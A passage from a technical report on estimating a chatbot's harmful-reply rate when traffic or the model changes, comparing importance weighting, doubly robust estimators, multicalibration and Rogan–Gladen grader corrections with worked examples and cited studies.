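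Lee (2026), in *Logistic Regression Equivalent Weights for Survey Inference*, distinguishes two ways of averaging weighted labels. The Horvitz–Thompson form divides by a fixed population size, as $\hat\theta_w$ divides by $n$, and is unbiased when the weights are known. The Hájek form divides by the sum of the weights. It can have a small bias, but multiplying every weight by the same wrong factor does not change the estimate, which is useful when the weights are estimated.

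### What the weighted sample is worth

Unequal weights make an estimate less precise. If every label had the same variance $\sigma^2$, the weighted mean would have variance $\sigma^2\sum w_i^2/(\sum w_i)^2$. An unweighted sample would have the same variance if its size were

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

This is the effective sample size as the survey statistician Leslie Kish defined it. In the example it is about 8,900, so reweighting seems equivalent to losing only 11% of the labels.

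The actual loss of precision for the harm rate is much larger. Nearly all the low-scoring labels are zero, so they add little to the variance, while most of the harmful turns are in the bin with a weight of 3. The importance-weighted mean has a standard error of 0.146 percentage points. An unweighted sample of only about 3,700 turns from traffic with a harm rate of 0.786% would have the same standard error.

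Counting harmful turns explains the difference. Kish's formula gives about 29 when applied to the 30.8 harmful turns alone. The calibration sample therefore contains roughly as much information as a later sample with 29 harmful turns, which would require about 3,700 turns at a rate of 0.786%. Poststratification also corrects for chance imbalances between the bins, which lowers the standard error to 0.133 points and raises the effective sample size to about 4,400.

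A developer who expects to reweight can prepare by labelling more turns from the rare, risky bins. In one of their simulations, Wu and Resnick took up to 200 items from each of ten score bands instead of a simple random sample. If 10,000 labels were split equally among the example's three bins, the standard error of the poststratified estimate would be 0.041 points, less than a third of its previous value. The extra precision is useful only if each bin's harm rate has not changed since the earlier data was collected.

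### Weights for many features

Poststratification is easy to explain and check because anyone can see which bin most affects the estimate. It works well with a few bins, but three score bins, twenty topics and ten languages make 600 cells, and the calibration sample has only about 31 harmful turns. Many cells would have no labels. Survey statisticians often use raking instead, which adjusts the weights until the totals for each feature match those in later traffic, without matching every combination of features. Lee notes that raking avoids empty cells but can produce highly variable weights, and that weighting does not automatically reduce bias.

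A classifier can handle far more features, including numerical summaries of a conversation's text. The developer pools $n_0$ earlier turns with $n_1$ later ones and trains the classifier to predict which period each turn came from. This step needs no harm labels. Among turns with features $x$, the pool contains on average $n_1f_1(x)$ later turns and $n_0f_0(x)$ earlier ones. If $g(x)$ is the predicted probability that a turn is from the later period, then

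$$w(x)=\frac{g(x)}{1-g(x)}\cdot\frac{n_0}{n_1}.$$

*Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) writes the weight the same way. With 10,000 turns from each period, the high bin contains 300 later turns and 100 earlier ones. The classifier should therefore give a 75% probability that a turn in this bin is from the later period. The odds are then 3 to 1, and the weight is 3. With 90,000 later turns, the odds would be 27 to 1, and multiplying by $n_0/n_1=1/9$ would again give a weight of 3.

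The classifier's probabilities have to be accurate, especially near 1. A prediction of 0.98 gives odds of 49, while 0.99 gives odds of 99, so an error of 0.01 can about double a weight. It is also a bad sign if the classifier can easily tell the periods apart, because it means the two periods have little in common. Given a timestamp or the model's version number, the classifier would separate them perfectly and leave no usable weights. Leaving out the version number solves the numerical problem, but it requires assuming that both versions are equally safe on turns that otherwise look the same.

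Other methods skip the classifier and estimate the ratio directly. One chooses the function $\beta$ that minimises a "Riesz loss":

$$\mathbb{E}_0[\beta(x)^2]-2\,\mathbb{E}_1[\beta(x)]=\mathbb{E}_0\big[(\beta(x)-w(x))^2\big]-\mathbb{E}_0[w(x)^2],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_0$ and $\mathbb{E}_1$ are averages over the earlier and later traffic. The equality holds because $\mathbb{E}_1[\beta]=\mathbb{E}_0[w\beta]$. The last term does not depend on $\beta$, so minimising the loss gives the function closest to the true weights, even though the evaluator never observes those weights. It also avoids dividing by a small estimated probability.

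Sometimes the evaluator has only averages from the later period. A company might tell an outside auditor what share of its traffic concerns medicines but withhold the conversations to protect its users. Survey calibration handles this case by changing the sample's weights as little as possible until the weighted averages match the known ones. Entropy balancing is a version that always gives positive weights. Sheng, Sun and Huang (2026), in *Transportable inference using target population summary statistics under covariate shift*, choose weights $p_i$ that sum to 1 and minimise $\sum_i np_i\log(np_i)$, subject to

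$$\sum_i p_i\,\Phi(x_i)=\bar\Phi_1 ,$$

where $\Phi(x)$ lists the features to match and $\bar\Phi_1$ is their later average. The solution has the form $p_i\propto\exp[\lambda^\top\Phi(x_i)]$, and the computer only has to find $\lambda$.

This method gives the right answer if either the harm rate or the logarithm of the true importance weight is linear in the matched features. In the first case, $m_0(x)=\beta_0+\beta^\top\Phi(x)$, so the weighted harm rate is $\beta_0+\beta^\top\bar\Phi_1$, which is the later average whatever the individual weights are. In the second case, the method recovers the true weights in large samples.

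The choice of features to match therefore matters a lot. Matching the shares of the three bins gives weights of 0.89, 1.89 and 3.00, as in poststratification. Suppose the auditor knows only that the average raw monitor score rose from 0.660% to 1.490%. Entropy balancing on that average gives weights of 0.96, 1.09 and 3.69 and an estimate of 0.854%. The ordinary regression estimate of 0.845% is also a weighted mean, with weights of 0.95, 1.21 and 3.60. Lee shows that any linear regression has such weights, which depend only on the features. The entropy balancing and regression weights both reproduce the later average score, but they give medium-scoring turns too little weight and high-scoring turns too much.

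Sheng and colleagues offer a more flexible model of the weights for cases like this and a test of whether it fits the reported averages. The model can have at most one more parameter than there are averages, so an auditor with a single average cannot learn much about the shape of the shift. Their intervals also allow for sampling error in the averages, which matters if the company calculated them from a small sample.

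### Combining weights with a model of harm

Weights and predictions can each be wrong, so it helps to combine them. The evaluator averages the predictions $\hat m(x)$ over later traffic, then adds the old residuals, reweighted to match that traffic:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{DR}}=\frac{1}{N_1}\sum_{\text{later}}\hat m(x_i)+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in L}\hat w(x_i)\,[y_i-\hat m(x_i)],$$

where $N_1$ is the number of later turns. Statisticians call this estimator doubly robust because it is right on average if either the predictions or the weights are right.

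The proof takes one line. For fixed $\hat m$ and $\hat w$, and with no conditional shift, the bias is

$$\mathbb{E}_1[\hat m-m_0]-\mathbb{E}_0[\hat w(\hat m-m_0)]=\mathbb{E}_0\big[(w-\hat w)(\hat m-m_0)\big],$$

because the average of any function over later traffic equals its $w$-weighted average over earlier traffic. Shi, Liu and Zhou (2026), in *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift*, use this identity in a more general problem. The bias is an average of products of two errors, so it is zero if either error is zero everywhere, and small if both are small.

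Suppose the developer uses the monitor's raw scores as predictions and slightly underestimates the shift, with weights of 0.90, 1.80 and 2.80. If the old harm rates still held, the later rate would be 0.786%. The average score alone would overestimate this rate by 0.704 percentage points, and the weighted labels alone would underestimate it by 0.048 points. The combined estimate would be too high by 0.035 points, about a tenth of the 0.352-point error without any weights.

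In larger problems, the evaluator has to learn both functions from data, which requires cross-fitting. Guerdan and colleagues require the product of the two errors to shrink faster than $1/\sqrt{N_1}$ as the two sample sizes grow together. Each error can then shrink more slowly than that rate, for example slightly faster than $N_1^{-1/4}$, which flexible machine-learning models can more plausibly achieve. Their method extends *Automatic Debiased Machine Learning for Covariate Shifts* (2023), which corrects the bias that regularisation and model selection introduce into estimated averages over new data.

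They also allow for missing ratings by dividing each importance weight by the probability that an annotator completes the task. If annotators skip half of the high-scoring turns in the example, each one they rate gets a weight of 6 instead of 3. This works only if the recorded features account for the skipping. If annotators skip the worst replies among the high-scoring turns, the estimated harm rate will be too low.

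Their experiments used "persona" ratings, for which a language model rates a reply while imitating a person with stated characteristics. The researchers gave these ratings to the outcome model as an extra feature for predicting human ratings and did not treat them as true labels. Poor persona ratings would therefore make the predictions less accurate without necessarily biasing the final estimate.

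They tested the method on three datasets. The first was fully synthetic. The second used 1,000 real conversations from PRISM, with GPT-5 standing in for human raters and scoring helpfulness from 1 to 100. Conversations on controversial topics were the source data, and unguided conversations were the target. The third used 300 conversations from DICES, a safety dataset with 25 human ratings per conversation, on a harmfulness scale from 1 to 4. The source conversations involved a single type of harm, while the target conversations involved several.

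The researchers varied the size of the covariate shift, the rate at which raters dropped out, and the quality of the persona ratings, and ran 40 trials for each setting. Each cell below gives the average absolute error, then the share of 95% intervals that contained the true average.

| Estimator | Synthetic | PRISM | DICES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted ratings | 0.73, 6% | 1.30, 0% | 0.10, 0% |
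| Weighted ratings | 0.48, 0% | 25.49, 0% | 0.17, 7% |
| Outcome model alone | 0.06, 44% | 0.83, 2% | 0.05, 4% |
| Doubly robust, weights from separate models | 0.07, 85% | 0.68, 82% | 0.05, 32% |
| Doubly robust, weights from the Riesz loss | 0.03, 100% | 0.46, 93% | 0.02, 86% |

Weighting alone did worse than no correction on both datasets with real conversations. Its 25-point error on PRISM is too large to come from a slightly wrong mix of conversations. Dividing by the number of ratings instead of the sum of the weights probably contributed. If the estimated weights average 0.7 instead of 1, the estimate is about 30% too low, or about 15 points for a mean rating of 50 on a 100-point scale. This problem affects the doubly robust estimator less because it weights only the residuals.

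Even the best version fell short of 95% coverage on DICES, the only dataset with real human ratings. With personas from actual language models, coverage was better when the persona ratings agreed more closely with the human ones, and the correlation between the two was 0.43 for GPT-5 and 0.23 for GPT-4o Mini. The study did not deliberately introduce conditional shift and estimated average ratings rather than rare events. An evaluator with thirty harmful turns would have much less information than these sample sizes suggest.

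### Multicalibration

Instead of estimating weights for each new period, a developer can try to build a predictor that needs none. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced multicalibration to prevent predictions from being systematically wrong for subgroups of people, including overlapping ones. Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *Universal adaptability*, applied the idea to estimates for new populations. They call a predictor $p(x)$ multicalibrated for a class of functions $C$ if

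$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}_0[\,c(x)\,(y-p(x))\,]\,\big|\le\alpha \qquad\text{for every } c \text{ in } C,$$

where $\alpha$ is a small tolerance. Each $c$ picks out or weights some part of the traffic, such as questions about drug combinations. The average residual has to be close to zero under every such weighting, not just overall. (Others call this version multiaccuracy and use "multicalibration" for a stricter condition.)

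The link to reweighting comes from setting $c$ equal to the importance weight. If $w$ belongs to $C$ and there is no conditional shift, then

$$\big|\,\theta_1-\mathbb{E}_1[p(x)]\,\big|=\big|\,\mathbb{E}_0[\,w(x)\,(y-p(x))\,]\,\big|\le\alpha .$$

The developer can therefore fit the predictor once and average it over each new week's traffic, without knowing how the traffic will shift. Kim and colleagues prove that the resulting estimate's error is at most slightly larger than the error from reweighting with the best model of the shift in a chosen class. This guarantee is weak if every model in that class describes the shift badly.

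To build the predictor, an algorithm starts with ordinary predictions and searches for a weighting under which the residuals do not average to zero. It adjusts the predictions to correct that error and repeats the search until it finds no more large errors. *MCGrad* (2025) describes a version for production systems that uses gradient-boosted decision trees, a method that adds many small trees one after another. The algorithm finds the groups using features that the developer chooses.

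In the example, predicting 1% for every medium-scoring turn is correct on average in the earlier period, but it is 0.5 percentage points too high for common painkillers and 2 points too low for drug combinations. Changing the predictions to 0.5% for painkillers and 3% for combinations leaves the bin's earlier average at 1%. It raises the bin's average prediction in the later traffic to 2%, because combination questions make up a larger share of that traffic.

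*Unbiased Prevalence Estimation with Multicalibrated LLMs* (Linder, Leeper and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with standard corrections that treat a classifier's error rates as fixed. Those corrections give wrong estimates when covariate shift changes the error rates, which can happen even if the classifier and the harm rate at every score stay the same. For example, a monitor that flags only high-scoring turns catches 65% of harmful turns in the earlier period. If only the mix of bins changes, it catches 76% in the later period, and its false-alarm rate rises from 0.8% to 2.4%.

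In their simulation, the bias of the standard methods grew with the size of the shift, while the multicalibrated estimator's bias stayed near zero. They then estimated employment in different US states from the American Community Survey and used a language model to classify political texts from four countries. Multicalibration substantially reduced bias in both. These populations differ by place rather than time, so the results support using the method when the mix of cases changes, but they don't show how often a deployed system's harm rates stay stable for months.

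*Multicalibration Boosting* cites earlier work in which multicalibrated predictors matched, and often beat, standard reweighting. But multicalibration needs enough labels to find and correct the errors in each group. With only about five harmful replies about drug combinations in the medium bin, an algorithm could easily miss a real difference between topics or find one that doesn't exist. Large shifts also weaken the guarantee. If the functions in $C$ never exceed 1 in absolute value but the importance weight reaches 50, the bound on the error can be as large as $50\alpha$.

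### When reweighting fails

Reweighting fails most clearly when overlap is missing, meaning that later traffic includes kinds of turns that never appeared earlier. Suppose the developer adds photo uploads, and 5% of later turns contain a picture of a prescription, while no earlier turn did. Even if the other 95% of turns have a harm rate of 0.786%, the overall rate could be anywhere from about 0.75% to 5.75%. Using the Horvitz–Thompson form amounts to assuming the new turns are harmless, while using the Hájek form amounts to assuming they have the average harm rate of the others. An outcome model can produce a prediction for the new turns, but only by extrapolating from turns without pictures.

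None of these estimators detects the new turns, because those turns do not appear in the labelled sample. The developer has to look for them in the later traffic, for example by reading turns that the period classifier assigns to the later period with near certainty. The honest options are then to label the new turns or to state that the reported rate excludes them.

Partial overlap produces extreme weights. If some kind of question grows from 0.01% of traffic to 1%, its weight is 100. A calibration sample of 10,000 turns contains one such question on average, and more than a third of samples contain none. If a sample contains one and its reply was harmful, that label adds one percentage point to the estimate. Capping the weights at 10 reduces that increase to 0.1 points, but it treats the question as 0.1% of later traffic instead of 1%. The cap reduces random error but adds bias, which the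 usual standard error doesn't include.

Omitted features bias the estimate even when overlap is good. When new questions about drug combinations make the medium-score bin more dangerous, weighting by score alone leaves the estimate too low. Weighting by score and topic gives the medium-scoring combination questions a weight of 5.67 and removes the bias. The standard error of the poststratified estimate rises from 0.133 to 0.178 points, but the root-mean-square error falls from 0.216 to 0.178. Features unrelated to harm can add variance without removing bias, so it is better to choose features that could plausibly affect the harm rate. Linder and colleagues likewise advise collecting calibration data that covers the main ways future populations may differ.

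Reweighting cannot correct a true conditional shift. If an edited system prompt had doubled the medium bin's harm rate, the old labeled data would contain no replies written under the new prompt. Even with perfect weights, the estimate would be 0.170 percentage points too low. A doubly robust estimator with correct old harm rates would have the same error, as would a multicalibrated predictor. Wrong weights can also produce a poor estimate, so Afrin and Shihab decline to infer a conditional shift from the failure of a single weighting procedure.

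Reweighting performs especially badly under a prevalence shift, because the mix of scores hardly changes and the weights stay close to 1. If such a shift had caused the example's rise to 0.956%, the reweighted estimate would be 0.392%. Correcting for a prevalence shift requires a method that assumes the score distributions among harmful and harmless turns are stable, rather than the harm rate at each score.

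## Correcting for a changed harm rate with an imperfect grader

Reweighting misses most of a prevalence shift, but a grader that reads the replies will still give more "yes" labels when harm becomes more common. If the developer knows how often the grader is wrong, they can estimate the harm rate from those labels.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Two error rates describe a yes-or-no grader. Its sensitivity $u$ is the share of harmful turns that it labels harmful, and its false-positive rate $v$ is the share of harmless turns that it labels harmful. The share of "yes" labels in period $t$ is therefore

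$$p_t = u\,\theta_t + v\,(1-\theta_t) = v + J\theta_t, \qquad J = u - v .$$

$J$, known as Youden's index, is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. Solving for the harm rate gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from a screening test:

$$\hat\theta_1 = \frac{\hat p_1 - \hat v}{\hat u - \hat v}.$$

Computing the later "yes" share $\hat p_1$ requires no new human labels. The estimated error rates $\hat u$ and $\hat v$ come from the calibration sample, so the method assumes that neither error rate has changed, but it makes no assumption about the harm rate.

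Suppose the grader in the worked example has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.5%, so $J$ is 0.895. It labels 0.776% of turns harmful in the earlier period and 1.356% in the later one. The raw share is too high in both periods, and it rises by only 75% even though the harm rate tripled. The correction gives (1.356 − 0.5) / 0.895, or 0.956%, which is the true later rate.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction for language-model graders and derive its variance. A small change in $\hat p_1$ moves the estimate by $1/J$ times as much, a change in $\hat v$ by $-(1-\theta_1)/J$ times, and a change in $\hat u$ by $-\theta_1/J$ times. The three quantities have roughly independent errors, so

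$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta_1)\approx\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{N_1}+(1-\theta_1)^2\,\frac{v(1-v)}{n_{\text{harmless}}}+\theta_1^2\,\frac{u(1-u)}{n_{\text{harmful}}}\right],$$

where $N_1$ is the number of later turns and the other two counts come from the calibration sample.

With ten million graded turns from the later period and a calibration set of 9,969 harmless turns and 31 harmful ones, the corrected harm rate has a standard error of 0.097 percentage points. If the grader's error rates have not changed, this estimate is about as precise as one from 10,000 new human labels from the later period. Uncertainty about the false-positive rate causes 65% of the variance and uncertainty about the sensitivity causes 35%, so grading more traffic would barely reduce it.

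### Weak graders and rare harms

The $J^2$ in the denominator makes the correction unstable when the grader is weak. As $J$ approaches zero, the "yes" share barely changes with the harm rate, and dividing by $J$ magnifies every error in the inputs.

| Sensitivity | False-positive rate | $J$ | Standard error (points) | Bias if the false-positive rate rises by 0.2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 0.895 | 0.097 | +0.221 |
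| 60% | 0.5% | 0.595 | 0.184 | +0.333 |
| 90% | 5% | 0.850 | 0.262 | +0.233 |
| 60% | 5% | 0.550 | 0.422 | +0.360 |

The table uses the later harm rate of 0.956% and the same calibration sample throughout. When harms are rare, $J$ alone is a poor guide to how precise the estimate will be. In the table, the grader with 60% sensitivity and few false alarms has a much lower $J$ than the one with 90% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate, but its estimate is more precise. This is because nearly all turns are harmless, so the false-positive rate affects far more turns than sensitivity does.

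When harm is very rare, even a good grader produces mostly false alarms. If the harm rate were 0.01%, the first grader in the table would label 0.509% of turns harmful, and 98% of those labels would be wrong. The corrected estimate would have a standard error of about 0.079 percentage points, eight times the harm rate, and would be negative in about 45% of calibration samples. Software usually sets negative estimates to zero, which avoids an absurd result but adds no information.

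Lee and colleagues also give an approximate rule for dividing a fixed number of calibration labels between harmful and harmless examples, which is to label $(1/p_1-1)\sqrt{v/(1-u)}$ harmless turns for each harmful one. In the example, this ratio is about 16 to 1, or 580 harmful turns in a sample of 10,000, and using it would cut the standard error to 0.082 points. In a simulation with 200 calibration labels, a version of this rule that first estimates the error rates from a small pilot gave shorter intervals than an even split.

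Finding 580 harmful turns is the hard part, because at the earlier harm rate a random sample would need about 190,000 labels to contain that many. If the developer searched only among turns the grader had already flagged, the grader would appear to have a sensitivity of 100%. Searching among turns the monitor scored highly would also overstate the grader's sensitivity, though by less, if the grader and the monitor tend to miss the same harms.

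### Four estimators and one slope

The developer could instead use the difference estimator, adding the earlier average residual to the later "yes" share. Its expected value is $p_1+\theta_0-p_0$. Since $p_1-p_0=J(\theta_1-\theta_0)$, its bias is

$$\theta_0+J(\theta_1-\theta_0)-\theta_1=(\theta_0-\theta_1)(1-J).$$

The estimator therefore captures only a fraction $J$ of any change in the harm rate. In the example, the bias is −0.648 × 0.105, or −0.068 percentage points, so the estimate averages 0.888%.

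More generally, an estimator can start from the earlier harm rate and add some multiple $\lambda$ of the change in the "yes" share:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda=\bar y_0+\lambda(\hat p_1-\hat p_0), \qquad \text{bias}=(\theta_0-\theta_1)(1-\lambda J).$$

Here $\bar y_0$ is the share of harmful turns in the calibration sample and $\hat p_0$ is the share the grader labelled harmful. Only $\lambda=1/J$ removes the bias for every possible change in the harm rate. Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that this choice gives exactly the Rogan–Gladen estimate. An evaluator whose labels come from elsewhere therefore has to divide by $J$, whichever formula they start with.

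| Estimator with old labels | $\lambda$ | Estimate, grader unchanged | Standard error (points) | Estimate, false-positive rate now 0.7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old rate carried forward | 0 | 0.308% | 0.055 | 0.308% |
| Tuned regression | 0.357 | 0.515% | 0.076 | 0.586% |
| Difference | 1 | 0.888% | 0.073 | 1.086% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.117 | 0.956% | 0.097 | 1.177% |

The tuned regression uses the slope that minimizes the estimate's variance within the earlier period. For yes-or-no labels, this amounts to assuming that the harm rates among "yes" turns and among "no" turns stay the same. In the earlier period, 35.7% of "yes" turns were harmful and the rest were false alarms. When harm becomes more common, a larger share of "yes" labels are correct, so 35.7% is too low.

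*Improving the output quality of official statistics based on machine learning algorithms* (Meertens, Diks and colleagues, 2020) analyses this choice for national statistics offices. An office might train a classifier to spot solar panels in aerial photographs, check it against human labels once, and then use it for several quarters. If the labels are a random sample from the target population, the estimator that assumes stable harm rates given the classifier's label (in this report's terms) always has the lower mean squared error. Once the true rate changes, that estimator has a bias proportional to the change, and more old labels do not reduce it. The bias of the Rogan–Gladen estimator is inversely proportional to the number of labels, as long as the error rates are stable. In the chatbot example, the Rogan–Gladen bias is about 0.003 points.

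The difference estimator is a reasonable compromise in small samples. With 10,000 old labels, its root-mean-square error is 0.100 points, close to the Rogan–Gladen correction's 0.097, but its 95% intervals cover the true rate only about 85% of the time. With 100,000 old labels, its error is 0.072 points, compared with 0.031 for the Rogan–Gladen correction, and its coverage falls to about 17%.

### Simulations and the cost in precision

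Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. They estimate accuracy, but the same method estimates a harm rate if "harmful" replaces "correct" as the positive label. Each simulated study had 1,000 test answers and 200 calibration answers, and they ran 10,000 studies at each of 21 accuracy levels. Intervals around the judge's raw score almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few levels where the two kinds of error cancelled out. Corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time at every level.

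They then fixed the test accuracy at 50% and varied the calibration set's accuracy from 25% to 75%. Only the Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed unbiased. If the judge had the same error rates as before ($J = 0.6$), the formula above implies that the difference estimator would be wrong by up to ten percentage points. The simulation kept the judge's error rates the same in both sets, so it confirms the algebra but gives no evidence about whether real judges' error rates stay the same.

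The tests on real data used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and random splits of votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' answers. Coverage was 95 to 99% for the six models tested, but the intervals for win rates were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. None of the seven judges tested on this benchmark was accurate enough for the correction to beat using the same number of human labels directly.

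*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, January 2026) proves that the Rogan–Gladen estimator has a larger variance than the difference estimator in large samples unless the judge is perfect. Tuned prediction-powered inference has the smallest variance of all. In simulations where the judge was right 60% of the time on both kinds of answer, Rogan–Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as the tuned ones.

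The gap was also large on real votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models, with about 40 to 50 human labels for calibration. The tuned intervals were 27 to 30 percentage points wide, and their coverage was close to the intended 90%. The Rogan–Gladen intervals ruled out little because they were 76 to 96 points wide, largely because the judges' $J$ values were between 0.14 and 0.46.

These comparisons use random splits of a single dataset, and Chen and colleagues leave changes in prevalence to future work. The better-performing estimators gain precision by using the harm rate in the calibration sample as evidence about the target's rate. The Rogan–Gladen correction takes only the grader's error rates from that sample. Ignoring the calibration sample's harm rate loses precision when both samples come from the same period, but it protects the estimate when the rate has changed.

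### When the grader's error rates change

If the later error rates are really $u_1$ and $v_1$, but the developer uses the old ones, the correction has a bias of

$$\frac{\theta_1(u_1-u)+(1-\theta_1)(v_1-v)}{J}.$$

Fiedler derives an equivalent formula for reusing one model's error rates on another. In the example, a rise in the false-positive rate from 0.5% to 0.7% adds 0.221 percentage points to the corrected rate, bringing it to 1.18%. A fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80% subtracts only 0.107 points. When a harm is rare, a 0.2-point change in the false-positive rate can matter about twice as much as a 10-point change in sensitivity.

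As with the monitor, new traffic alone can change the grader's false-positive rate. If the grader wrongly flags 0.3% of harmless low-scoring turns, 2% of medium-scoring ones and 6% of high-scoring ones, its overall false-positive rate is 0.50% on the earlier traffic and 0.72% on the later traffic. Error rates can therefore change even when evaluators use the same judge and prompt on both datasets, which is the reason Lee and colleagues give for assuming stable rates. They acknowledge that length, style or type of question could affect the judge differently across datasets, and they suggest correcting separately within groups, such as short and long replies, and then combining the results. With only 31 harmful turns, a developer could hardly estimate sensitivity in each of the three score bins, but could estimate separate false-positive rates.

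Drift in the grader's error rates can also make a rising harm rate appear to fall. Suppose the harm rate rises from 0.308% to 0.398% while the false-positive rate falls from 0.5% to 0.4%. The grader gives fewer "yes" labels than before, and correcting with the old error rates gives an estimate of 0.287%. The developer would conclude that the chatbot had become slightly safer, even though the harm rate had risen by 29%.

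Fiedler found such reversals when two models shared one calibration. The models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered exam questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Judges read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the correct answer, and the answer key supplied the true labels. For the shared calibration, Fiedler estimated each judge's error rates from Qwen's answers alone and used them for both models, as an evaluator might if Qwen were the existing model and Gemma its proposed replacement. The table gives Gemma's lead in accuracy, in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge and 95% intervals in brackets.

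| Method | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Raw judge labels | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference, separate labels | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |

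In biology, the judge accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. Correcting with the judge's error rates on Qwen's answers more than doubled the judge's error. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, gave an estimate of −21.8 points with the same method. Using separate error rates for each model removed the confidently wrong estimate, but the interval was too wide to use because the judge's $J$ on Gemma's answers was only 0.09.

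Fiedler recommends reporting each model's $J$ and the difference between the two values, $\Delta J$, before trusting a shared correction. In biology, both measures clearly indicated a problem. In mathematics, the interval for $\Delta J$ included zero, yet the shared correction still produced a confident deficit for Gemma where the models were practically level. Passing the check is therefore weak reassurance, especially for rare harms, because the rise in the false-positive rate from 0.5% to 0.7% changes $J$ by only 0.002. An evaluator should look at the false-positive rate itself, which requires human labels from the later period.

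Two versions of a model may differ less than Gemma and Qwen do, and a harm grader may be better than these judges. But developers are most likely to reuse old error rates when they upgrade a model, and the new version's failures may look different to the grader.

### SignalCount's overcorrection

If the grader or monitor gives scores, a fuller correction is possible using expectation maximisation (EM). The method starts with the old harm rate at each score and a guess at the new overall rate. It multiplies the old odds of harm at each score by the ratio of the guessed overall odds to the old overall odds, then averages the resulting probabilities over the later traffic to get a better guess. It repeats this until the guess settles. The result is the harm rate that best fits the later scores, assuming that the distribution of scores hasn't changed among harmful turns or among harmless turns.

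Agius-D'Arrigo, Ju and colleagues (2026) tested it in *SignalCount*, which describes a commercial system that estimates how many of a customer's records match a criterion written in plain language. A fast classifier scores up to 1,000 sampled records. A fixed table converts each score into the probability that a slower language-model judge would accept the record, and the system averages those probabilities. This assumes that the judge's acceptance rate at each score is stable, whatever the criterion.

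Over 1.66 million pairs of scores and verdicts, the probabilities from the system's first table added up to 1.01 times the number of accepted records. But the estimates for individual criteria were pulled towards the average, which is the error that a prevalence-shift correction is supposed to remove. With a refitted table, the median error was +28.7% for criteria that matched fewer records than average and −7.1% for those that matched more.

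EM brought the sum of all estimates to 0.96 times the sum of the true counts but raised the median absolute error from 28.7% to 66.7%. It removed too much where the system had estimated a match rate below 1%, reducing the total from 1.09 to 0.05 times the truth. Where the system had estimated more than 20%, EM raised the total from 0.89 to 1.15 times the truth. Two simpler corrections of the Rogan–Gladen type, tested on a smaller set of estimates, returned zero for every criterion with a true rate below 1%, though their totals were within 8% of the truth for criteria with true rates above 5%. Agius-D'Arrigo and colleagues suggest that EM failed because the distribution of scores among matching records differs between criteria. They kept the uncorrected average and widened its interval instead.

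This study uses the production judge's verdict as the truth instead of a human label, and its shift is between criteria and customers rather than between periods. A single chatbot should usually vary less between two periods. Even so, EM fails in a similar way in the worked example. Applied to the three monitor bins, it gives a later harm rate of about 5.5%, nearly six times the true rate. Much of the growth in the medium and high bins came from new users asking harmless questions about medicines, but EM can account for that growth only by raising its estimate of the harm rate.

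### Choosing which relation to hold fixed

Without later labels, an evaluator has to hold fixed either the harm rate at each score or the distribution of scores given harm. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P_t(y=1\mid s)}{P_t(y=0\mid s)}=\frac{\theta_t}{1-\theta_t}\cdot\frac{P_t(s\mid y=1)}{P_t(s\mid y=0)} .$$

If the harm rate $\theta_t$ changes and the score distributions do not, the odds of harm change at every score. The assumptions of fixed score distributions and fixed odds at each score therefore cannot both hold when the harm rate changes, unless the score perfectly separates harmful from harmless turns. Neither assumption holds in a mixed shift, like the one in the worked example.

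The best starting point for choosing between the two assumptions is the likely cause of the change. If new users arrive and the chatbot is unchanged, it makes sense to assume that the harm rate at each score and topic stays fixed, and to use importance weighting. If the traffic is steady but a new version fails more often, it is more plausible that the grader's error rates stay fixed, especially if the grader reads the reply as well as the question. Meertens and colleagues, like Wu and Resnick, defend this second assumption for cases where the label comes first and shapes the text. For a chatbot, the argument works only if the new version's failures leave the same traces in the text as the old version's did.

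Later scores can also provide evidence against the assumption that score distributions are stable. If the assumption held, the Rogan–Gladen correction would give the same estimate wherever the developer drew the line between "yes" and "no". In the worked example, flagging only the high bin gives 3.4%, and flagging the medium and high bins gives 12.2%. Sampling error cannot explain that gap, so the developer should reject the assumption for this monitor. Matching estimates would not prove the assumption, and the check is impossible with a grader that has only two labels. There is no equivalent test for the assumption that the harm rate at each score is stable.

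Calculating both estimates shows how much the result depends on which one is used, but the true rate may not lie between them. For the monitor, the estimates are 0.786% and 5.5%, and the true rate of 0.956% is between them. In the earlier variation where the developer made the riskiest answers safer, the mix of scores and both estimates were the same, but the true rate was 0.306%, below both estimates.

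The two assumptions give closer results when the grader is more accurate. With 90% sensitivity and a 0.5% false-positive rate, they give 0.515% and 0.956%. With 98% sensitivity and a 0.02% false-positive rate, they give 0.904% and 0.956%.

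## Forecasting the rate before release

Reweighting and grader corrections both use data from the later period, even if only monitor scores or grader labels. That data doesn't exist before a release, but the developer already has the new model and can see how it answers questions that users asked the old one.

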